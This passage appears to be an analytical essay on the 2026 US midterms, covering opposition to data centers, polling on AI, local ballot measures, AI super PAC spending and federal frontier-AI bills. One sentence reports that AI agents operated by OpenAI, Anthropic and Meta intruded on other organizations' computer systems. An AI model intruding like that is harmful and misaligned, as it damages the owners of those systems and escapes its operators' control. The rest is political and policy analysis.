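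The two surveys also allow a rough test of John Zaller's theory that voters take their opinions from party leaders. President Trump openly supported data centers, writing in August that communities should refuse them only if they "want to end up being backwards and poor". If Republican voters had followed him, the parties' voters should have moved apart during the campaign. Between August and November, opposition to a local data center rose from 76 to 87 percent among Democrats and from 52 to 62 percent among Republicans, so the gap hardly changed. However, some other Republican politicians were attacking data centers, so Republican voters weren't hearing a single party line.

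Opposition also depended on how close the data center would be. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026), a review of the year's polls and results, cites a Stockton University survey of New Jersey voters. They split 40 to 40 percent on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Some people who would vote against a local project evidently don't want to stop the industry.

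### From half a percent to 57 percent

Pollsters got very different results when they asked how much the issue mattered. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected several of the low figures just before the vote, and Lundry compared others with the surveys taken on Election Day.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published October 23 | Most important issue in deciding one's vote, in the respondent's own words | Under 0.5 percent AI or data centers, tied for 19th |
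| New York Times/Siena in battleground states, published October 4 | The same | Under 1 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US today | 3 percent AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3 percent AI data centers |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29, paid for by OpenAI | Most important issue in one's vote, out of 15 | 3 percent data centers, 14th |
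| Cygnal, after the election | What drove one's vote | 1 percent AI, last |
| NBC News exit poll, November 3 | How much of a factor AI and data centers were in one's vote for Congress | 23 percent crucial, 33 percent major |
| AP Voter Poll, November 3 | How important AI data centers were to one's vote | About 25 percent crucial |

These results are compatible because the first six polls asked for a single answer, while the two Election Day surveys used factor questions. Even the economy, the top answer in the October 23 poll, got only 22 percent. In NBC's exit poll, by contrast, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Including the 56 percent for AI and data centers, voters rated almost four of these five issues that highly on average.

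The results of the two Election Day surveys were closer than the headlines suggested. About a quarter of voters in the AP poll called data centers crucial, as did 23 percent in NBC's. The 56 percent figure also includes voters who called them a major factor. CBS News likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because CBS and NBC have traditionally shared an exit poll.

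AI ranked low among top issues, but some voters cared about it. It ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Reason points out that nobody would have named data centers as a top issue in 2024.

An experiment by TrueDot shows how much question wording matters. TrueDot randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that second half, 33 percent reported an influence. Because the assignment was random, the wording almost certainly caused most of the 24-point gap.

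OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but that can't explain a difference between two halves of the same survey. It is less clear which version is better. The direct question encourages people to say the issue mattered somewhat, while the yes-or-no question gives hurried respondents an easy way to skip the next one. Neither group was asked whether they would otherwise have voted for someone else. People's own ratings of an issue's importance are poor evidence of that, as Leeper and Robison found for older issues.

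### Electricity bills or AI

Lundry argues that this was "an affordability election" and that data centers were the part of the affordability problem voters could see. Towns can also vote to reject a data center, which they can't do with grocery prices. In the TrueDot poll, 23 percent said higher electricity bills were their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent each for harm from AI and strain on the grid, and 13 percent for water use. A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill.

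Bills appear less dominant in other surveys. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental damage and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life. In the Gallup poll, according to Slade and colleagues, 72 percent cited one or the other. Bills were clearly an important complaint, but they may have topped TrueDot's results partly because of how TrueDot asked the question. Some of the anger was directed more at politicians than at the facilities. In the same TrueDot poll, 28 percent said that feeling ignored by politicians had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the facilities.

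AI itself seems to have been a vaguer worry. At an event Mills reports on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it, but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. This fits Anton Leicht's view that AI becomes salient through older grievances. It also means that a question about "AI and data centers", like the exit poll's, combines at least two concerns that a legislature would have to handle separately.

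### What campaigns paid for

By early September, campaigns had spent over $45 million on advertising that mentioned data centers, apparently because they thought the issue could win votes. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which Democrats advertised on what the group calls tech accountability. It puts the cost of those advertisements at about $60 million by late October. From 2020 to 2024, the group says, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

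Newsweek puts advertising against data centers by Democratic campaigns and allied groups at $140 million, much more than Tech Oversight's $60 million, even though Newsweek's figure covers a narrower subject. The two may have treated outside groups differently, or advertisements that mention data centers only in passing. Both figures are too uncertain to use in calculating votes per dollar.

A Washington Post analysis cited by Hashim and colleagues ranked technology and AI sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising by spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. Most of these ads connected the industry to the cost of living or to corruption. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of giving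 $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Some ads attacked candidates for accepting help from AI companies' super PACs. A few were about the technology itself, including one in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

Tech Oversight considers this spending decisive evidence, because campaigns test a message before paying to air it and more than 130 of them reached the same conclusion. But the campaigns did not reach it independently. Party committees post suggested messages on public web pages, called redboxes, so that outside groups can use them without illegal coordination. The House Democrats' committee mentioned AI and data centers on its pages for almost half of the key battleground races. Campaigns also watch one another's advertising, so a few early tests may have persuaded many of them. Just before the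 election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly, and Reason reported that candidates had begun to drop it.

Republicans were divided. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their own ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. In an August memo, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted sponsored a bill to stop companies from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households and small businesses, but it failed. Trump's praise for data centers made it harder for Republicans than for Democrats to turn against them.

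### Counting the ballot measures

Press reports counted 41 local measures on November 3, Lundry counted 47, and Miklian counted 42. The figure of 41 comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), whose classification makes it possible to compare the lists by type.

| Type of measure | Bonatesta | Lundry | Miklian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, moratoriums and conditions on developers | 21 | 26 | 26 |
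| Decisions on particular sites or projects | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory votes | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| General zoning, review and voter-approval rules | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 47 | 42 |
| Won by the side opposing data centers | 40 | 46 | 42 |

Lundry's list has six more measures than Bonatesta's: four moratoriums in Maine, one ban and one advisory vote. Lundry's count comes from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes voter-approval rules if their purpose was to stop a data center. Miklian appears to have left out the five general rules because their text does not mention data centers. That would explain why Lundry's measures cover ten states and Miklian's cover eight, since North Dakota and Wisconsin had only general rules.

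Opponents' only defeat was on one of the general rules, so the first two counts include it but Miklian's does not. *Reason* reported two defeats the day after the vote, but later counts have one. The total in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) matches the other total of 47 only by coincidence, since it adds six votes from earlier in the year to the 41 from November 3. Four more votes were due in December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

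The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected new rules for large developments by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the rules would have required an independent review and a public hearing. They would not have affected the large data center that the town had already approved. The mayor, who opposed the rules, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. The result does not show that voters wanted more of them.

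Most of the other results were lopsided, and the side opposing data centers got a median of about 77 percent. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings with about 80 percent of the vote on each, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. Alhambra, a California city of 80,000 people, voted 83 percent for a ban. Opponents averaged 79 percent in votes on particular projects but 51 percent on the five general rules. A rule in Grove City, Ohio, that requires a public vote on large developments passed with 55 percent.

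### Republican towns

The measures passed both in places that had supported Trump and in places that had not. Miklian matched 38 of his 39 jurisdictions to the 2024 presidential results and found that 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77.0 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent of voters opposed data centers. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent opposed them.

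The Trenton result could not have come from Democrats alone. If the people who voted on the measure were divided between the parties as in 2024, and every Harris voter opposed data centers, Harris voters would supply 23.0 of the 79.7 percentage points. The other 56.7 points would have to come from Trump voters, at least 74 percent of whom would have opposed data centers. The same calculation for Granville puts opposition among Trump voters at half or more. These minimums would be lower if many Republicans stayed home in 2026, but only an enormous change in turnout would remove Trenton's Republican majority against data centers.

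These results are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, since the places that voted were not a random sample. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures, roughly a quarter of one percent of the number who voted in the 2022 midterms. State polls suggest that people elsewhere held similar views. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October survey in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

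Local ballot measures also let Republicans oppose data centers without giving up their party. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

### Whether data centers decided races

Any effect of data centers has to be separated from a large national swing toward Democrats. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. They had won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. By the afternoon of November 5, according to Bonatesta, Democrats had gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers and Republicans in none. Trump was unpopular, and voters were unhappy about prices, corruption and a war. A Democrat who talked about data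 centers would probably have done well that year anyway.

The Massachusetts researchers argue that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. The industry was unpopular, and CBS News reports that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But this would have happened even if the issue had changed nobody's mind. Suppose 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans all vote for their own party. If 87 percent of the Democrats and 62 percent of the Republicans oppose data centers, as in the exit poll, there are 435 Democratic opponents and 310 Republican ones, so 58 percent of opponents vote Democratic.

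Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research survey released by the environmental group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). This suggests that Democrats had gained a new issue on which voters trusted them more. That trust is useful for the next campaign, but many of the people who preferred Democrats on data centers presumably preferred them on most other issues too.

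Newsweek tried to connect the issue to individual defeats. It had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and after the election it reported that the incumbents who lost were mostly boosters. For the Senate, it wrote that two of the five defeated Republicans, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. It may have meant to include Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had received a lot of industry money but whom it did not list as a booster. Its House figure of 87 percent (13 of 15) is correct but covers only the defeats known by the day after the election.

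The more serious problem is that Newsweek did not compare the losers with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 174 of 200 House Republicans had booster scores and 15 of the 200 were chosen at random to lose, an average of about 13 losers would be boosters, the same number Newsweek found. Republicans scored much higher than Democrats on data centers (3.64 against 1.97), and nearly all incumbents who lose in a Democratic landslide are Republicans. A useful comparison would test whether boosters lost more often than skeptical Republicans in similar districts.

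However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis posted on X that Reason cites. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too. A simpler possibility is that campaigns advertise most in close races, while Democrats in safe seats don't need to. If so, comparing vote shares would make almost any advertising look harmful. The finding is a reason not to assume that the message worked, but it doesn't show that the message lost Democrats votes.

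Some surprising individual results support the data center explanation, but they could also have other causes. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, finds signs that the issue contributed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Andrews's victory in South Carolina may be another example. However, Scher (2026), in *Ranking the Best (and Worst) Democratic Senate Candidates*, notes that some of the Democrats who most exceeded expectations came from the clergy or health care rather than politics. Andrews is a doctor who also campaigned hard against data centers, so her result alone can't show whether her background or her position on data centers helped her.

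The Ohio Senate race is one of the more plausible cases of data centers deciding an election, because Brown made them central to his campaign and his opponent, Husted, had a record to attack. Brown won by about five points, so the issue would have had to move about 2.5 percent of voters from Husted to Brown to decide the race. That is nearly as many as the 3 percent who named data centers as their top issue nationally, and some of those people were already Democrats. The share may have been higher in Ohio, and people with other top concerns may also have switched. Data centers could therefore have decided the race, but only if their effect was unusually large.

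Brad Carson, who leads a network of super PACs that favor AI safety rules, argues that small groups of intense voters matter because politicians win by combining them. Hashim and colleagues support this with a comparison to abortion and guns, which is partly fair, since neither has usually been a top issue for most voters. But an intense group changes a result only if its members would otherwise have voted differently or stayed home, and no published poll shows how many opponents of data centers fit that description. Hashim judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures, which seems the best reading so far. The "background music" forecast was fairly good for Congress. The State of AI forecast came true in some local elections, such as the council vote in Festus, Missouri, but remains unproven for higher offices.

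The issue of data centers can shape policy even if it decided no major race. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, had promised to halt approvals of new data centers. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of planned American data center capacity. In a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal that Mills describes, AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, but respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

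### Data that could identify an effect

The most direct evidence of whether data centers changed votes would come from a panel survey that began before they became a major issue. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and had similar views of him and of the economy in 2025, researchers could check whether those who already disliked data centers were more likely to vote Democratic in 2026. Opinions recorded only in November 2026 would be much less useful, because some people adopt their party's position after choosing the party, as Gabriel Lenz found for other issues.

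Election returns by precinct would allow another test. Suppose the Democratic share rose from 40 to 49 percent in precincts near a proposed data center, and from 40 to 47 percent in similar precincts farther away. The 2-point difference would be an estimate of the project's local effect. If the nearby precincts cast a tenth of the district's votes, this effect would add only 0.2 points to the Democratic share across the district. The method would miss any effect shared by both groups of precincts, such as that of anger about electricity prices, because it measures only the difference between them.

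Researchers could also compare Democrats on the same ballot. The national swing affects all of them, so if opposing data centers won votes, a candidate who campaigned against them should have done better than those who ignored the subject. Candidates also differ in fame and in the quality of their opponents, which would distort the comparison, particularly for someone as well known in Ohio as Brown. Some counties publish anonymous records of individual ballots. Where a data center measure was on the ballot, these records would show how many people voted both to restrict data centers and for a Republican, though not why.

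A randomized experiment would be the best way to measure the effect of advertising. A campaign could send some households a message about data centers, others a message about prices and the rest nothing, then survey all of them about their vote. Campaigns routinely run such tests on small samples before they buy airtime, so some may already know how well the data center message worked, but they have little reason to publish the results before 2028.

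## AI research: the dispute over safety rules and the pace of development

Most candidates who campaigned on AI in 2026 attacked data centers. Far fewer talked about the research that uses the largest data centers to develop frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Legislators had been writing rules for that research since 2024, so it was an issue in legislatures before most voters had heard of the bills. The rules address dangers that a data center's neighbors can't see, such as a model that helps criminals attack computer systems or one that its developer can't control.

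### State laws and the attempts to block them

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Representative Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

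A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored, imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025. Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, has sponsored a federal bill on the subject.

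Much of the industry wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. The compromise collapsed when she withdrew her support, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The vote shows that the ban had become a political liability, but some senators who voted to remove it may still have opposed state regulation of AI.

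That fall, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill but failed again. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Leicht reports that even the order's supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress acted.

### Rules for frontier AI in 2026

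In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation that again centered on preemption, with some protections for children. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* recounts that, around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data center construction until strong AI rules were in place. They were using data centers as leverage over AI research, since laboratories need more compute to train larger models.

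Trump signed another executive order in June, which set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although the order denies creating one and Congress never voted on it.

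The main bill in Congress began as a compromise between the parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls "a patchwork of state regulations".

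House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This is fairly good evidence that AI had become a prominent issue in Congress, although only some of the bills concerned frontier research.

### Appeals from inside the industry

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents they operated had intruded on other organizations' computer systems. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

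Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he compared their pleas for regulation to a "Trojan horse", since large companies can afford rules that would hold back smaller competitors. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 could be accused of judging their own work, but they weren't running rival companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

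In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which gave Vance's suspicion some support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. In November Amodei publicly asked for much stronger rules, including government power to block risky training, but still opposed a general pause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic had changed its position or had only been drafting what it thought could pass.

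Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. That objection would be weaker if both countries agreed to limits. The two governments started a dialogue on AI after a summit in September, and when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". He gave no details, so it is still unclear whether either country would accept a limit on research.

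### The three proposals of December

In a September letter to the Senate, safety groups had asked for, at a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026).

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that meet much of this list. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

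| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | No binding federal standard, but the government could order a pause | Needs approval in advance | Must meet government standards |
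| Pace of research | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The last row matters most for research. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could require companies to keep humans meaningfully involved in development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so companies that expect to automate research in 2027 might do so before the rules applied.

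None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from 2025, when the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and from the bipartisan draft of June 2026, which would have overridden them for three years. Part of the change reflects who wrote the bills. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

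### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the main pro-industry super PAC network, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a single federal law in place of state rules. Its main opponent, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers and supports candidates in both parties. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, object mainly to the industry's political power. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes their donors and results.

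| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million; some of its researchers | AI industry employees, unions of teachers and professors, Democratic donors |
| Competitive general elections | Backed three Republicans, who all lost | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost | Everyone they opposed lost |

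By November 6, industry groups had spent $27.9 million on races and the other side $44.4 million. These totals omit some of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis reporting that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores was running for Congress. The Intercept found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts Leading the Future's share at $8.2 million. If the two counts are comparable, Bores's supporters spent about $13 million. He lost, but the industry gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation"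 of AI companies. Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI.

Leading the Future then grew cautious. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman canceled a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. It spent $200,000 on a congressman who had cosponsored an AI "kill switch" bill. Its largest general election bet was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

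### Winning in a one-sided year

The results are much weaker evidence about AI as an issue than Public First suggested, because party explains nearly all of them. Gage names four Democrats whom Public First supported, and all four won, including Wiener, who took Pelosi's old seat. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Voters who wanted AI safety rules had no reason to treat the two groups so differently. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's candidate, a Democrat, beat Public First's Republican.

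Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record, with eleven defeats for eleven targets. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If nine in ten Republicans in close races were going to lose anyway, a group that picked nine of them at random would see all nine lose about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but many other things could have decided a single race. Gage herself warns that the effects of money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

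The same caution applies to figures that combine industries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. AI groups on all sides reported only about $72 million, so most of the $250 million was probably crypto money. According to The Intercept, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

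The money could still influence policy. A politician who sees a colleague lose after accepting AI money may refuse it next time, even if the money had nothing to do with the defeat. Leading the Future wanted to make legislators afraid to support regulation, and the belief that it failed may affect Congress more than any votes it changed.

### What people think about the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 and gives the percentages of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

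| Poll | Key wording | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly" | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Stop or slow down powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77 | Not published | Not published |
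| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI technology "is developing too fast" | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | AI "is advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71 | 82 | 59 |

CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart, yet their totals differ by 22 points. In the CBS poll, 12 percent wanted to stop development altogether, compared with 30 percent in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason to stop and implied that the halt would be temporary, which probably explains much of the gap. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure than all five, with half of voters saying AI was moving too fast.

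Interested parties report poll results that favor their own positions. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *2028*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), cites polling in which only 24 percent favored a pause and 66 percent supported continued development. But most of that 66 percent, or 53 percent of all respondents, also wanted stronger safeguards, and many of them might have chosen "slow down" if the poll had offered it.

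More Americans worry that AI will take jobs than that it will destroy humanity. When YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 and 43 percent in June 2025. In August 2025, 71 percent told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about 8 in 10 adults thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half wanted high priority given to competing with China, the White House's main argument against a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

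In October, about 3 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. If 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, then fewer than one in twenty of them consider it the top problem, even if everyone who named it is among them. The share who put AI research first must be smaller, because these answers also cover data centers, jobs and chatbots, and no published poll separates them.

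Opinions on the pace of AI may be dividing by party. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 10 points in January and between 22 and 27 in the fall, after Trump had rejected a slowdown. The share of Republicans who said "too fast" was 54 percent in both Fox News's January poll and AP-NORC's September poll, while the Democratic share was 12 points higher in the later poll. If the change is real, it came from Democrats, whereas Zaller's theory would predict that Republicans followed Trump. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this is weak evidence.

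In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025, before the campaign, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented regulatory plans whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety ahead of innovation. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and across the seven countries the preference didn't depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

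### Whether concern about data centers carries over to research

People may oppose data centers partly because they want to slow AI and have no other way to do it. Lehane, who has no incentive to exaggerate this, calls the buildings a "proxy" for wider worries and says opposing them "offers a tangible way to stand up to a technology". Some politicians have made the connection explicit. Abdul El-Sayed, who rallied outside the Saline data center site before winning Michigan's Senate race, called in October for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve themselves.

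The other reading is that opposition to data centers is about electricity bills, land and noise, and would end if companies paid for their own power and built elsewhere. Newsweek's scores for members of Congress support this reading, because the parties were far apart on data centers but close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voters also judge the parties differently on data centers and AI. Battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, but in the AP-NORC poll 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

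The timing suggests that worry about AI has causes other than data centers. In January 2026, before local governments had adopted most of their restrictions on data centers, a Fox News poll found that 59 percent of respondents thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thinks AI executives' warnings about lost jobs and other risks added to an existing distrust of technology companies. Unease about AI may therefore have contributed more to opposition to data centers than the other way around.

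The second reading fits the 2026 campaign better, since AI research decided hardly any votes and few candidates discussed it. The first may still describe where the issue is going. A survey could test the first reading by asking the same people about a local data center, their electricity bill and a slowdown in research. If opponents of data centers are no more likely to favor a slowdown than other people of the same party with similar worries about AI, then opposition to data centers has not carried over to research.

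### Expectations for 2028

Lehane predicts that AI will be the "number-one issue" in the 2028 presidential election. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who criticizes the lack of federal regulation, also expects AI policy to be the most important issue, but the two disagree about what voters will want.

McGuire expects a backlash as more capable models lead to job losses, misuse and government surveillance that affect people personally. He cites studies in which the abilities of leading models doubled about every four months. Over 32 months, that rate multiplies the starting level by 256, roughly his figure of 250 by the election. His argument is weakest in moving from capability to politics. Models improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, yet hardly anyone ranked AI first among issues in the midterms. If abilities keep growing at this rate and unemployment stays low, his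 forecast may fail even though his technical premise was right.

Lehane expects familiarity to reduce fear. He says about half of the country uses AI tools several times a week, and that regular users trust AI more than others. But people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it. Researchers could test this with panel surveys that track whether people trust AI more after they start using it. If use keeps spreading and the share of people who say AI is moving too fast doesn't fall, Lehane will have been wrong. OpenAI also has an interest in persuading candidates that opposition to AI is temporary.

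Leicht gives a reason that depends less on voters. Presidential primaries reward candidates who stand out within their own party, and AI divides both parties. Vance will have to defend the administration's record, which gives critics of the technology industry such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis a chance to distinguish themselves. Newsom can't turn fully against AI without upsetting donors and supporters in California. Leicht would be wrong if the leading candidates in each party took similar positions, or if Congress passed a law in 2027 that most of them accepted.

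To be the top issue in the ordinary sense, AI would have to overtake the economy, which far more voters named first in 2026. Recessions and wars can shift voters' answers that much within two years, so a sudden wave of layoffs blamed on AI might too. But many of the people affected would probably name jobs as their top issue. Anyone testing these forecasts should decide before 2028 whether to count such answers as AI.
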